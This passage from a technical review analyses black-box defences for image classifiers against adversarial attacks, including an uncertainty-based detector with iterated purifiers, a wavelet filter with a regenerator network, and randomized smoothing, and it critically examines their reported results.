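$w$ is the weights, $D$ is the labelled training images, $q_\theta$ is the learned distribution and $p(w)$ is a distribution chosen before training. The KL term measures how far the learned distribution is from the chosen one, and the other term favours weights that predict the labels well. The labels are the original classifier's predictions on the same images used to train the copy. Because the detector also shares the copy's VGG architecture, it is in effect a second copy that estimates its uncertainty.

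Let $p_i$ be the list of class probabilities from draw $i$, and $\bar p$ the average over all draws. The two uncertainty formulas come from Shridhar, Laumann and Liwicki (2018), in *Uncertainty Estimations by Softplus normalization in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks*:

$$\text{aleatoric}=\frac1S\sum_{i=1}^{S}\big[\mathrm{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^{\top}\big],\qquad \text{epistemic}=\frac1S\sum_{i=1}^{S}(p_i-\bar p)(p_i-\bar p)^{\top}.$$

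The term $\mathrm{diag}(p_i)$ is a square table with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Aleatoric uncertainty is high when individual draws spread their probability over several classes, and epistemic uncertainty is high when the probabilities differ from draw to draw.

If a network has two classes, "stop" and "yield", and every draw gives each class a probability of 0.5, the diagonal of the aleatoric table adds up to 0.5 and the epistemic table is all zeros. If half the draws instead give "stop" a probability of 1 and the other half give "yield" a probability of 1, the aleatoric table is all zeros and the epistemic diagonal adds up to 0.5. Each class averages 0.5 in both cases, so a single list of probabilities would look the same for both.

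The formulas produce tables, but the thresholds are single numbers, and the article doesn't explain how it reduces each table to one number. Adding up the diagonal, as in the example, is the natural choice. The reported values for GTSRB, the traffic-sign set, are around 0.05, so they can't be averages over the diagonal, which would be at most 0.023 for 43 classes.

The 2021 paper uses the two terms slightly differently from the standard account. In that account, given in *Quantification of Uncertainties in Probabilistic Deep Neural Network* (2025), aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance of the best weights, which more data can reduce. Theagarajan and Bhanu write that aleatoric uncertainty rises when a class has few training images, and Shridhar and colleagues also suggest gathering more data to reduce it. On the standard account,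 a shortage of images would raise epistemic uncertainty instead. The difference doesn't affect the loop, because a high value of either kind sends the image to the purifiers, but it could mislead anyone who tried to diagnose an image from the two values.

There is some reason to expect adversarial images to score high. Each draw puts the boundary between classes in a slightly different place, so the draws disagree about an image that an attack has barely pushed across it. But an attack can also push an image deep into the wrong class, where all the draws might agree. The detector therefore relies on adversarial images usually scoring high, which the defender has to check by experiment.

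### Setting the thresholds

The defender attacks the copy to find out how much uncertainty an adversarial image causes. The attack can change each pixel value by at most 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store.

Theagarajan and Bhanu use three attacks. IFGSM repeats the gradient-sign step described earlier. BIM takes smaller steps and, after each one, clips any pixel value that has moved too far. PGD also takes small steps and projects the image back into the permitted region. When the limit is on the largest change to any pixel, clipping and projection are the same operation, so the three attacks are closely related.

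The defender runs the attacked images through the detector, computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each uncertainty, and sets

$$T_1=\mu_{\text{aleatoric}}-3\sigma_{\text{aleatoric}},\qquad T_2=\mu_{\text{epistemic}}-3\sigma_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

For example, if the weak attacks produced a mean aleatoric uncertainty of 0.078 with a standard deviation of 0.008, $T_1$ would be 0.054, about the value used for GTSRB. If the uncertainties follow a normal distribution, only about one in 740 of these weakly attacked images falls below a given threshold. Theagarajan and Bhanu set the thresholds this low to allow for unseen attacks.

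The defender sets this threshold without using any clean images. The usual method is to decide how many false alarms are tolerable, set the threshold accordingly, and measure how many attacks it detects. Here the defender fixes the share of attacks to detect and accepts however many false alarms result. There are likely to be many, because changing each pixel by one brightness level probably leaves the uncertainty of many images almost unchanged. A threshold below the uncertainty of nearly all the weakly attacked images will therefore be below that of many clean ones too.

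### The purifiers and the number of rounds

The purifiers are four existing designs, all built on generative networks that work in front of any classifier:

- MagNet passes the image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, so that details unlike those in its training pictures tend to disappear.
- PixelDefend uses a network that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and shifts the image's pixels towards more probable values.
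- ShieldNets uses the same kind of network to map adversarial images to nearby ones that the classifier should get right.
- Defense-GAN searches the pictures that a generative network can produce for the one closest to the incoming image.

The main tests use the first three. In the article's result tables, Defense-GAN appears only for Fashion-MNIST.

Averaging helps because one purifier may remove a fragment of the perturbation that another misses. If three purifiers made independent errors of equal size, the average would have about 58 per cent of a single purifier's typical error. The real gain must be smaller, since all three start from the same attacked image and probably make some of the same errors. Theagarajan and Bhanu also argue that averaging keeps a purifier from getting stuck, because each round starts from an image that no single purifier produced. The defender trains each purifier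 separately and can add or remove one without retraining the rest.

To choose $M$, the defender attacks the copy again with perturbations of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, purifies each resulting image six times, and records how far each round moves the image in $\ell_2$ distance. When this distance levels off, further rounds achieve little. Theagarajan and Bhanu settled on three rounds for GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 pixels square, and four for MS-Celeb and MIO-TCD, whose images are larger. The limit $M$ also prevents an attacker from keeping the purifiers running forever by sending images that never pass the detector.

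Theagarajan and Bhanu suggest that low-risk applications could omit the detector and purify every image $M$ times. This avoids the repeated measurements, but it alters every clean image and the system can no longer reject any image.

### Where the copy is used

The defender uses the copy mainly to generate adversarial images, first for the thresholds and then for $M$. The copy never processes a user's image. The detector is trained directly on the original's stored answers, so the defender could build it without training an ordinary copy.

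It is less clear whether the purifiers' training depends on the copy. Theagarajan and Bhanu describe the purifiers as independent of any classifier, which would mean that they learn from pictures alone. But the researchers also say they trained the whole framework to defend the copy before moving the framework in front of the original. The purifiers' training may well use adversarial images, and in that case an outside defender would get them from the copy.

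Either way, attacks on the copy only need to resemble attacks on the original closely enough to set two thresholds and one whole number. This is easier to achieve than making the copy good enough to serve its answers to users, because the copy doesn't have to be right about each image.

### How often the detector is wrong

Theagarajan and Bhanu tested the detector on a mixture of harmless images and adversarial images made with IFGSM at a perturbation of 0.05. They report its accuracy, false positives and false negatives. These three figures add up to 100 per cent in each row, so they are shares of all the images in the test. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of harmless images. The article doesn't give the number of harmless images, so the last column assumes that they made up half the test.

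| Dataset | Correct (%) | Harmless but flagged (%) | Adversarial but missed (%) | Share of harmless images flagged, if half are harmless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.51 | 3.95 | 2.54 | 7.9 |
| GTSRB | 91.06 | 6.36 | 2.58 | 12.7 |
| MIO-TCD | 87.74 | 9.77 | 2.49 | 19.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.34 | 15.26 | 5.40 | 30.5 |
| MS-Celeb | 72.93 | 20.15 | 6.92 | 40.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 69.05 | 23.94 | 7.01 | 47.9 |

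On that assumption, the detector flags nearly half of the harmless images in Tiny ImageNet and misses 14 per cent of the adversarial ones.

Theagarajan and Bhanu prefer false alarms to misses because they consider a missed attack more damaging. That is sensible for a single image, but attacks are rare in most deployed systems. If 10 of every 10,000 images were adversarial and the CIFAR-10 rates held, the detector would send the purifiers about nine of those 10, along with some 3,050 harmless images.

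At a perturbation of 0.2, the detector's accuracy rises to between 92.58 and 98.34 per cent. Some improvement makes sense because larger perturbations are easier to spot. However, the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 also falls, from 15.26 to 3.65 per cent. It should not have changed, because a stronger attack doesn't alter clean images and the thresholds come from weak attacks. Either the thresholds or the set of harmless images must have differed between the two tests. Perhaps the harmless images included attacked ones that had failed to fool the original, since a stronger attack leaves fewer of those.

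### Purifying harmless images

These false alarms would matter little if purification left harmless images recognisable. Theagarajan and Bhanu report that it does, but their test is too easy. They took images that IFGSM had altered without causing the original classifier to misclassify them, purified them once, and compared the classifier's predictions before and after. The predictions matched for between 97.4 per cent (MS-Celeb) and 99.5 per cent (MIO-TCD) of the images.

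This test used only the images that kept their class under attack, which were 2,617 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,276 Tiny ImageNet images. Such images are probably far from any decision boundary, so they will probably keep their class under purification too. The test left out images that a small change would cause to be misclassified, whose class a purifier is most likely to change. It also stopped after one round, whereas a flagged image can go through three or four.

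A better test would run every clean test image through the complete loop and report the accuracy and the number of rejections. The article gives neither figure, so an owner can't tell how often the defence would misclassify or reject ordinary users' images. This is a serious gap, especially for datasets like Tiny ImageNet where false alarms are common.

### Accuracy under transfer attacks

In the main experiments, an attacker who knows nothing about the defence runs transfer attacks from a VGG copy of the original classifier. Theagarajan and Bhanu give this copy the same architecture and training data as the defender's, so that neither side knows more about the original.

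The table shows results for IFGSM, except in the last column, which gives the worst result across IFGSM, BIM and PGD. The Tiny ImageNet figures are top-5 accuracies, which count an answer as correct if the true class is among the five most probable. The "regained" column gives the share of the accuracy lost under attack that the defence restored.

| Dataset | Perturbation | Clean, no defence (%) | Attacked, no defence (%) | Attacked, defended (%) | Regained (%) | Worst of three attacks, defended (%) |
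|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 0.1 | 96.45 | 28.93 | 89.26 | 89 | 86.18 |
| MIO-TCD | 0.05 | 94.68 | 20.37 | 85.80 | 88 | 82.48 |
| MS-Celeb | 0.05 | 90.32 | 25.81 | 70.38 | 69 | 65.78 |
| Tiny ImageNet (top 5) | 0.1 | 72.30 | 12.76 | 46.34 | 56 | 42.86 |

These are large gains, and on traffic signs and vehicles the defence recovers most of the lost accuracy. It does less well on faces and on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. Doubling the perturbation to 0.1 lowers the defended accuracy under IFGSM from 85.80 to 77.04 per cent on MIO-TCD and from 70.38 to 63.44 per cent on MS-Celeb.

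The test conditions favour the defence, though, because Theagarajan and Bhanu used the same three attacks to set the thresholds, choose $M$ and produce the test images. Each time, they ran the attacks on the same kind of network trained on the same images. They also tried six query-based attacks and timed how long an informed attacker needs to break the system, but those results are better discussed with the other tests of such attackers.

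When the defender also had half of the owner's MIO-TCD training images, the copy's accuracy rose by 4.5 points, but the defended accuracy in the table rose only from 85.80 to 86.39 per cent. On Tiny ImageNet, the extra images raised the copy's top-5 accuracy by 1.2 points and the defended accuracy by 4.0. The undefended accuracies are the same with and without the extra images, so the attack apparently did not change. On Tiny ImageNet, at least, most of the gain probably came from better purifiers or a better detector.

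Combining purifiers seems to help. The ensemble beat MagNet, PixelDefend and ShieldNets on their own in all 36 of the article's comparisons, which covered four datasets, three attacks and various settings. Its lead over the best single purifier ranged from 0.3 to 4.3 points. The comparisons overlap a good deal, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be luck.

The best combination of purifiers is much less certain. On CIFAR-10 under IFGSM, MagNet and ShieldNets together reached 77.23 per cent, and adding PixelDefend raised this to 77.86. On Fashion-MNIST under BIM, all four purifiers together reached 89.32 per cent, and leaving out PixelDefend raised this to 89.68. These differences are less than one point, too small to favour any combination when the standard deviations are three to five points.

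The 36 comparisons don't show that repeated purification helps, because the single purifiers also ran inside the loop. A fair test would place the same ensemble in front of the original classifier and purify each image once. The paper should have included this test, because the loop is its main novelty.

### What happened to the rejected images

Theagarajan and Bhanu don't report how many images the system rejected or whether a rejection counts as a mistake. The uncertainty values beside their accuracies give some idea of both. For GTSRB under IFGSM, the images purified by the ensemble have a mean aleatoric uncertainty of 0.0481 and a standard deviation of 0.0076, and the threshold is 0.0541. If the values are roughly normally distributed across images, about 21 per cent of the purified images still exceed the threshold. Counting those as mistakes would limit accuracy to about 79 per cent,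 but the reported accuracy is 89.26 per cent.

On MIO-TCD under PGD at 0.1, images purified by PixelDefend have mean uncertainties of 0.0652 and 0.0733, above the respective rejection thresholds of 0.0604 and 0.0689. The system should therefore reject most of them, yet the reported accuracy is 65.72 per cent.

There are two likely explanations. The accuracies may cover only the images that the system accepted. In that case, the GTSRB system answered roughly four in five attacked images and got 89 per cent of those right, or about 70 per cent of all attacked images. Or the researchers may have sent every image to the original classifier after the last round, so that the figures describe a system that never rejects anything. An owner would want to know which, since the two systems would behave very differently in use.

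The uncertainty values also cast doubt on Theagarajan and Bhanu's argument that an attacker gains nothing by increasing the perturbation because the system will reject the resulting images. When the IFGSM perturbation on MIO-TCD goes from 0.05 to 0.1, the ensemble's accuracy falls by almost nine points, but the mean aleatoric uncertainty rises only from 0.0527 to 0.0547, still well below the threshold of 0.0604. The mean epistemic uncertainty also stays below its threshold. Extreme perturbations may trigger rejection, but many of the new mistakes at 0.1 probably pass the detector.

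### What Theorem 1 proves

The paper also offers a theorem about how far purification can go. Let $X$ be a clean image of true class $Y$, let $\Delta$ be the set of perturbations up to the permitted size, and let $L$ be the original's loss. The purifier receives the attacked image $X+\delta$ and returns an image $X'$ that is also within the permitted distance of $X$. Theorem 1 states that the purifier's average loss can't be lower than the average of

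$$L(X+\beta_0,Y),\qquad \beta_0=\arg\min_{\beta\in\Delta}L(X+\beta,Y).$$

$X+\beta_0$ is the image near $X$ for which the original's loss on the correct label is lowest. Such an image exists because the loss is continuous and $\Delta$ is compact (closed and bounded). No purifier can do better than return this image every time, because an average of losses can't be lower than the smallest possible loss.

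This is correct but has little bearing on real purifiers. To find $\beta_0$, a purifier would need the clean image and its true class, but it has only the attacked image. Suppose each picture is a single pixel, and the original classifier assigns class A to values below 0.5 and class B to values above, with more confidence further from 0.5. A clean A picture has the value 0.45, a clean B picture has 0.55, and the attacker, who may change either by up to 0.1, turns both into 0.50. The ideal purifier would return 0.35 for the A picture and 0.65 for the B picture, but a real one receives 0.50 both times, so it can't distinguish the pictures or reach the bound for both.

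Theagarajan and Bhanu nevertheless claim that their purified images reach it, because the images stop changing after $M$ rounds and the uncertainties level off at about the same point. But an image also stops changing when the purifiers have no further effect on it, however bad the result. For example, a purifier that turned every picture into the same grey square would be useless, yet its output would not change after the first round.

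The accuracy results also contradict the claim. The permitted perturbations include making no change, so the loss at the bound is never higher than the loss on the clean image. If the purified images had reached the bound, the original classifier should have classified them about as accurately as clean ones, or better. On GTSRB, it scored 89.26 per cent on purified images under IFGSM, against 96.45 per cent on clean images, and on Tiny ImageNet the gap was 26 points. The levelling-off is still a reasonable basis for choosing $M$, since there is no point in running rounds that change nothing, but it doesn't show that the perturbation has gone.

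## Filtering and rebuilding images without the original training data

Theagarajan and Bhanu's defender needs pictures of the kind the owner used, which an outsider may not have. Nayak, Khatri and colleagues propose a system for this case, called DBMA, in the 2024 workshop paper *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks*. A fixed filter removes most of the fine detail from every incoming image, a neural network called the regenerator fills in new detail, and the original model classifies the result. DBMA has no detector and never rejects an image. The defender uses a copy of the original model to tune the filter and train the regenerator.

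### A coarse picture plus details

The filter uses the discrete wavelet transform, which turns an image into a smaller, coarse picture and a set of detail coefficients, numbers that record what the coarse picture leaves out. The simplest version, the Haar wavelet, works on blocks of four pixels. For a block with values $a,b$ in the top row and $c,d$ in the bottom row, it computes

$$s=\tfrac12(a+b+c+d),\quad h=\tfrac12(a-b+c-d),\quad v=\tfrac12(a+b-c-d),\quad g=\tfrac12(a-b-c+d).$$

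The coarse coefficient $s$ is twice the block's average. The details $h$, $v$ and $g$ measure the differences between left and right, top and bottom, and the two diagonals. A block with values 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 gives $s=1.2$, $h=0.2$, $v=0.4$ and $g=0$. These four numbers are enough to recover the pixels exactly; for example, $a=\tfrac12(s+h+v+g)=0.9$. Setting the details to zero makes all four pixels 0.6.

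The coarse coefficients form a picture half as wide and half as high, which the transform can split again. Each further level splits only the coarse picture and leaves the existing details unchanged, according to *Overview of multilevel wavelet decompositions*, a guide to the Python library PyWavelets. Nayak and colleagues use two levels, which turn a CIFAR-10 image, 32 pixels square with three colour channels, into three coarse pictures of 8 by 8 and about 2,880 details. They use Daubechies wavelets, a family that includes the Haar wavelet and longer ones with overlapping blocks. Two other families gave almost the same results.

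### Why throw the details away

Nayak and colleagues compared the wavelet coefficients of clean and attacked images and found that attacks changed the details most and the coarse picture least. But they report a normalised difference, presumably the change relative to the coefficient's own size, and a perturbation that changed coarse and detail coefficients equally would give the same result. For example, if an attack moves every pixel value up or down at random by 8/255 (about 0.031), a typical Haar wavelet coefficient of either kind also changes by about 0.031. A coarse coefficient in a mid-grey area is about 2 after two levels of decomposition, so it changes by less than 2 per cent, while a detail coefficient of 0.05 changes by more than 60 per cent.

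The filter can work solely because most of an image's content is in the coarse picture and a few large detail coefficients, mainly around edges, while the perturbation is spread over all the coefficients. Dropping the small coefficients therefore removes more of the perturbation than of the image.

This is fortunate, because researchers disagree about whether attacks favour fine detail (high frequencies). *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) argues that the answer depends on the dataset, and that the belief in a high-frequency preference spread because most experiments used CIFAR-10. Even on CIFAR-10, *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that classifiers are sensitive to both low-frequency and high-frequency perturbations. In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang,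 Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that the perturbation was mostly in the details after one split, but that after further splits much of it was in the finer parts of the low-frequency bands.

Later work gives the premise some support. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that the damage tends to grow with frequency, although attacks disturb the phase, which carries shape and structure, at every frequency. In *Trans-defense*, Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025) repeated the wavelet observation and trained a denoiser based on it, but they also retrained the classifier, which an outside defender can't do.

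None of this protects the coarse picture, because the filter always keeps the coarse coefficients. With Haar wavelets, an attacker who brightens all 16 pixels of a 4-by-4 block by 8/255 changes one coarse coefficient and no detail coefficients, so the filter doesn't remove the change.

### Tuning the filter

The defender builds the system as follows:

1. Copy the original with Black-Box Ripper, the evolutionary method of Bărbălău and colleagues, which also supplies synthetic images. In the main tests the original is an AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and the copy is a ResNet-18.
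2. Attack the copy to make an adversarial version of each synthetic image.
3. Split all these images into wavelet coefficients. Keep every coarse coefficient and the largest $k$ per cent of the details, set the other details to zero, and turn the result back into an image. Repeat this for each $k$ from 1 to 50.
4. Send the filtered images to the original, compare its answers with those for the unfiltered clean images, and choose $k$.
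5. Train the regenerator on the filtered images, using the copy.
6. Put the filter and the regenerator in front of the original.

Let $c_k$ be the share of clean synthetic images that keep their class after filtering, and $a_k$ the share of attacked images that, once filtered, the original classifier puts in the same class as their clean versions. As $k$ rises, $c_k$ rises because the images get sharper, but $a_k$ peaks and then falls because the filter lets through more of the perturbation. Nayak and colleagues choose the $k$ at which the sum of the two levels off, which is 16 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. At $k=16$, the filter keeps about 460 of the 2,880 detail coefficients, or 21 per cent of all coefficients counting the coarse ones.

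The sum weights clean and attacked images equally, so an owner who expects few attacks should probably choose a higher $k$. The pseudocode in Nayak and colleagues' supplement (2024) instead counts only the attacked images and picks the $k$ with the fewest changed answers. That rule would give a lower $k$, because $c_k$ is still rising when $a_k$ peaks. The published values follow the rule in the main paper.

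Black-Box Ripper may also bias the choice of $k$. It searches for images that the original classifies with high confidence, and such images probably keep their class under heavier filtering than real photographs do. The defender would then set $k$ too low for real users.

Choosing $k$ also takes many queries. Testing 50 settings on a clean and an attacked version of each synthetic image takes 100 new queries per image, or 5 million for a set of 50,000. Using a random sample of 1,000 images would take 100,000 queries and would probably work nearly as well.

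### Training the regenerator

The regenerator is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image through several layers and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine structure from the shrinking layers to the enlarging ones. It learns from the synthetic images what sort of detail usually goes with what the filter leaves, but it can't recover the details deleted from a particular image.

Write $x$ for a clean synthetic image, $\bar x$ for its filtered version, $\bar x'$ for the filtered version of its attacked twin, and $R$ for the regenerator. Let $A$ be the copy's logits and $p$ its probabilities. The regenerator minimises

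$$-\cos\big(A(R(\bar x)),A(x)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(R(\bar x'))\,\|\,p(R(\bar x))\big)+\|R(\bar x)-x\|_1+\|R(\bar x')-x\|_1.$$

The cosine term rewards the regenerator when the copy's logits for the rebuilt clean image point in the same direction as its logits for the original clean image. The KL term penalises any difference between the copy's probabilities for the rebuilt attacked image and the rebuilt clean image. The last two terms, together called the spatial loss, keep both rebuilt images close to the original clean image, pixel by pixel. All the terms have equal weight.

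Only the cosine and KL terms need the copy's gradients, and the copy's weights stay fixed. The spatial loss compares only pixels, but the defender still uses the copy to make the attacked images.

The defender makes those images once, by attacking the copy alone, so DBMA's regenerator never trains on attacks aimed at a system that includes it. In adversarial training, by contrast, the defender commonly generates new attacks as the network improves.

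### An attacker who copies the whole system

In the test, the attacker treats the filter, the regenerator and the original classifier as one black box and copies it with Black-Box Ripper, the same method the defender used. The attacker then computes adversarial images on the copy and sends them to the real system. This is a harder test of the defence than Theagarajan and Bhanu's main one, in which the attacker copied only the original classifier. The attacker's copy is a half-size AlexNet in one version of the test and a full AlexNet, like the original, in the other.

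The main attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that run without manual tuning. In the supplement, the largest permitted change to a pixel value is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for SVHN. Both are smaller than the 0.05 to 0.2 in Theagarajan and Bhanu's accuracy tests.

For comparison, Nayak and colleagues tested two defences that need no training. SIT applies random transformations to the image, and RDG drops and displaces pixels at random.

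| Dataset | Defence | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, half-size AlexNet copy (%) | AutoAttack, full AlexNet copy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 82.58 | 11.65 | 8.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | SIT | 51.16 | 29.08 | 26.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | RDG | 67.58 | 29.64 | 24.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | DBMA, filter only | 77.92 | 34.02 | 21.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | DBMA | 73.77 | 50.63 | 40.56 |
| SVHN | None | 94.49 | 46.79 | 40.16 |
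| SVHN | SIT | 68.72 | 50.57 | 47.63 |
| SVHN | RDG | 92.68 | 58.35 | 53.79 |
| SVHN | DBMA, filter only | 94.21 | 58.47 | 51.49 |
| SVHN | DBMA | 90.91 | 71.71 | 66.18 |

DBMA recovers 43 to 55 per cent of the accuracy lost to the attacks. Without the regenerator, the filter does slightly worse than RDG against the full AlexNet copy, but it harms clean images much less.

PGD lowered DBMA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than AutoAttack did, although AutoAttack is usually the stronger attack. With PGD attacks built on the half-size copy, accuracy was 42.71 per cent, and with those built on the full-size copy it was 31.72 per cent. AutoAttack probably stops once an image fools the attacker's copy, which leaves the image only just across that copy's decision boundary and perhaps not across the original's. PGD uses all of its 20 steps to push the image further. The PGD figures are therefore the better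 guide to how well DBMA resists transfer attacks.

DBMA filters every image, which makes the classifier less accurate on clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on clean images rises by about half, from 17.42 to 26.23 per cent. If all mistakes are equally bad, the defence improves overall accuracy only when attacks make up at least about a fifth of the traffic. On SVHN, the threshold is about an eighth. The defence is therefore worthwhile only if the classifier's owner expects many attacks or considers a successful attack much worse than an ordinary mistake. A detector in front of the filter could reduce the added errors on clean images, if it raised fewer false alarms than Theagarajan and Bhanu's did.

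### Where the protection comes from

The supplement reports results for different values of $k$, with and without the regenerator. The table shows its CIFAR-10 results for the attacker with a full AlexNet copy. The row for $k=0$, the setting that keeps only the coarse picture, comes from the main paper.

| Details kept, $k$ (%) | Clean, filter only (%) | Clean, with regenerator (%) | AutoAttack, filter only (%) | AutoAttack, with regenerator (%) |
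|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.19 | – | 9.35 | – |
| 1 | 42.75 | 56.08 | 15.80 | 30.55 |
| 2 | 50.17 | 60.34 | 21.92 | 40.50 |
| 4 | 59.14 | 65.82 | 25.08 | 38.26 |
| 8 | 69.89 | 70.37 | 27.73 | 41.08 |
| 16 | 77.92 | 73.77 | 21.34 | 40.56 |
| 50 | 82.58 | 75.19 | 10.44 | 25.41 |

The original classifier recognises almost nothing when the filter keeps no details. When it keeps half of them, the filter alone leaves clean accuracy unchanged but offers almost no protection. Nayak and colleagues write that $k=16$ with the regenerator gives the best accuracy under attack. That holds for the half-size attacker's copy, but here $k=8$ is half a point better. The last column also rises and falls between $k=2$ and $k=16$, which suggests that results vary by a couple of points from run to run. A better reason to choose $k=16$ is that it keeps more clean accuracy than $k=8$ without clearly reducing protection.

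It also matters which details the filter keeps. Keeping a random 16 per cent gives a clean accuracy of about 42.6 per cent, and keeping the smallest 16 per cent gives 31.25 per cent, practically the same as keeping none. Nayak and colleagues also tried a Fourier filter, which removes every frequency above a cut-off. Combined with a regenerator, it gave a clean accuracy of 74.13 per cent, close to DBMA's, but its accuracy under AutoAttack from the half-size copy was only 35.47 per cent, against 50.63 per cent for DBMA. Keeping the largest coefficients, including those for sharp edges, therefore seems to work better than just removing high frequencies.

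The tests of the losses are more revealing:

| Losses used to train the regenerator | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, half-size copy (%) | AutoAttack, full copy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regenerator | 77.92 | 34.02 | 21.34 |
| Cosine | 78.96 | 33.81 | 21.81 |
| Spatial | 78.85 | 35.51 | 23.77 |
| KL | 9.82 | 8.98 | 8.98 |
| Cosine and spatial | 79.75 | 34.64 | 23.59 |
| Cosine and KL | 62.06 | 43.05 | 32.26 |
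| KL and spatial | 65.94 | 46.14 | 38.26 |
| All three | 73.77 | 50.63 | 40.56 |

Nayak and colleagues introduce the regenerator to restore lost detail. The cosine and spatial losses train it to do this, but together they add less than two points of clean accuracy and little protection against attacks. Adding the KL loss raises accuracy under attack by 16 or 17 points and lowers clean accuracy by six points. The regenerator therefore helps mainly by making the copy classify attacked images as it would clean ones.

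With the KL loss alone, accuracy is 9.82 per cent, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The regenerator probably learned to ignore its input, or nearly so. Ignoring the input would reduce the KL loss to zero, because the copy would give the rebuilt attacked and clean images identical probabilities. The other losses prevent this by tying the rebuilt picture to the clean one.

These results also show that the defence works much better with the copy's gradients. A regenerator trained on only the spatial loss, which doesn't require those gradients, reaches 35.51 and 23.77 per cent. Training with all three losses raises both figures by 15 to 17 points.

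The filter still helps. In the supplement, a regenerator without it reached 37.16 per cent against the half-size copy and 22.40 per cent against the full-size one, both well below the complete system's results.

### Better copies for the attacker

Nayak and colleagues stress in their abstract that DBMA works even when the attacker's copy has the same architecture as the original, but a larger network makes a stronger attack. When the attacker used a ResNet-18, as the defender did, DBMA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 29.48 per cent under AutoAttack and 21.93 per cent under PGD. They reason that larger networks make more accurate copies and so give better gradients.

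A stronger copy helps the attacker much more than the defender. Changing the attacker's copy from a half-size AlexNet to a ResNet-18 lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 21 points, while the same change to the defender's copy raised it by only three to five points. A defender can therefore manage with a modest copy, but can't assume the attacker will use one too.

DBMA's accuracy also depends on how the attacker copies the model. When an attacker made a full AlexNet copy with the hard-label method of Sanyal and colleagues, accuracy fell to 32.57 per cent under AutoAttack and 24.94 per cent under PGD. A ResNet-18 copy made this way might lower accuracy further, but the supplement doesn't test that combination. The defender can use the same method in place of Black-Box Ripper. Accuracy was then 72.45 per cent on clean images and 51.0 per cent under AutoAttack from the half-size copy, almost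 the same as with Black-Box Ripper. DBMA can therefore protect an original that returns only hard labels, if the owner allows the millions of queries that such copying takes.

The tests also don't isolate the gain from purification, because they attack the undefended original and the defended system with different adversarial images. Each set of images is computed on a copy of the system it targets, and the tables don't give the accuracy of these copies. If the defended system is harder to copy, part of the gain comes from weaker attacks and not from better purification. A real attacker could prepare images from both copies and use whichever worked.

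Every attack in these tests is a transfer attack. Nayak and colleagues didn't test attackers who refine an image by querying the live system, or attackers who have the weights of every part. *FlowPure* (2025), which describes a purifier, reports that robust accuracy dropped sharply for all the defences it studied once the attacker had full gradients, which an attacker with the weights could compute. DBMA may not have been among those defences, but nothing in its design suggests that it would do better.

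### Small networks and small pictures

An AlexNet with 82.58 per cent accuracy poorly represents a deployed classifier. The supplement includes one test on a more accurate classifier, a ResNet-34 that scored 95.66 per cent on CIFAR-10. When the defender's copy was a ResNet-18 and the attacker's was an AlexNet, DBMA raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.85 to 56.65 per cent. When the copies were swapped, accuracy rose only from 11.82 to 25.11 per cent. Clean accuracy fell by seven to nine points. The defence carries over to a better network, but that network still misclassifies about three in four attacked images when the attacker has the larger copy.

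Both datasets contain pictures 32 pixels square, and the filter may well be less effective on larger ones. Two levels of splitting reduce a CIFAR-10 image to an 8-by-8 coarse picture, which is too small to recognise much in. A photograph 224 pixels square, a common input size for classifiers, would keep a 56-by-56 coarse picture, which is large enough to show many objects clearly, and the filter would pass any perturbation in it. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) reports that leading defences on ImageNet, a large set of full-size photographs, were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended networks. The leading CIFAR-10 defence did not have this weakness, because images that small have little range of frequencies. Good results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN are therefore weak evidence that DBMA would protect a classifier of ordinary photographs. A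 defender using it on such photographs would at least have to split the image more times and choose $k$ again.

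## Answering from a randomly smoothed copy

Purifiers and filters repair images for a network that the defender can't change. DUCD, Li and colleagues' system, instead answers users from the copy. It protects the copy with randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over the copy's answers to many noisy versions of each image. Smoothing comes with a proof that perturbations below a certain size can't change the answer, while DBMA and Theagarajan and Bhanu's loop have no guarantee.

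### How noise produces a guarantee

Let $f$ be the copy and $\sigma$ the noise level. The smoothed classifier is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ adds a separate random number to every pixel value, and each number comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. This noise is usually far larger than an adversarial perturbation. Adding it to a clean image and to the attacked version therefore produces heavily overlapping sets of noisy images, and $f$ gives similar answers for both.

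Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most frequent class under noise and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ gives the same answer for every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

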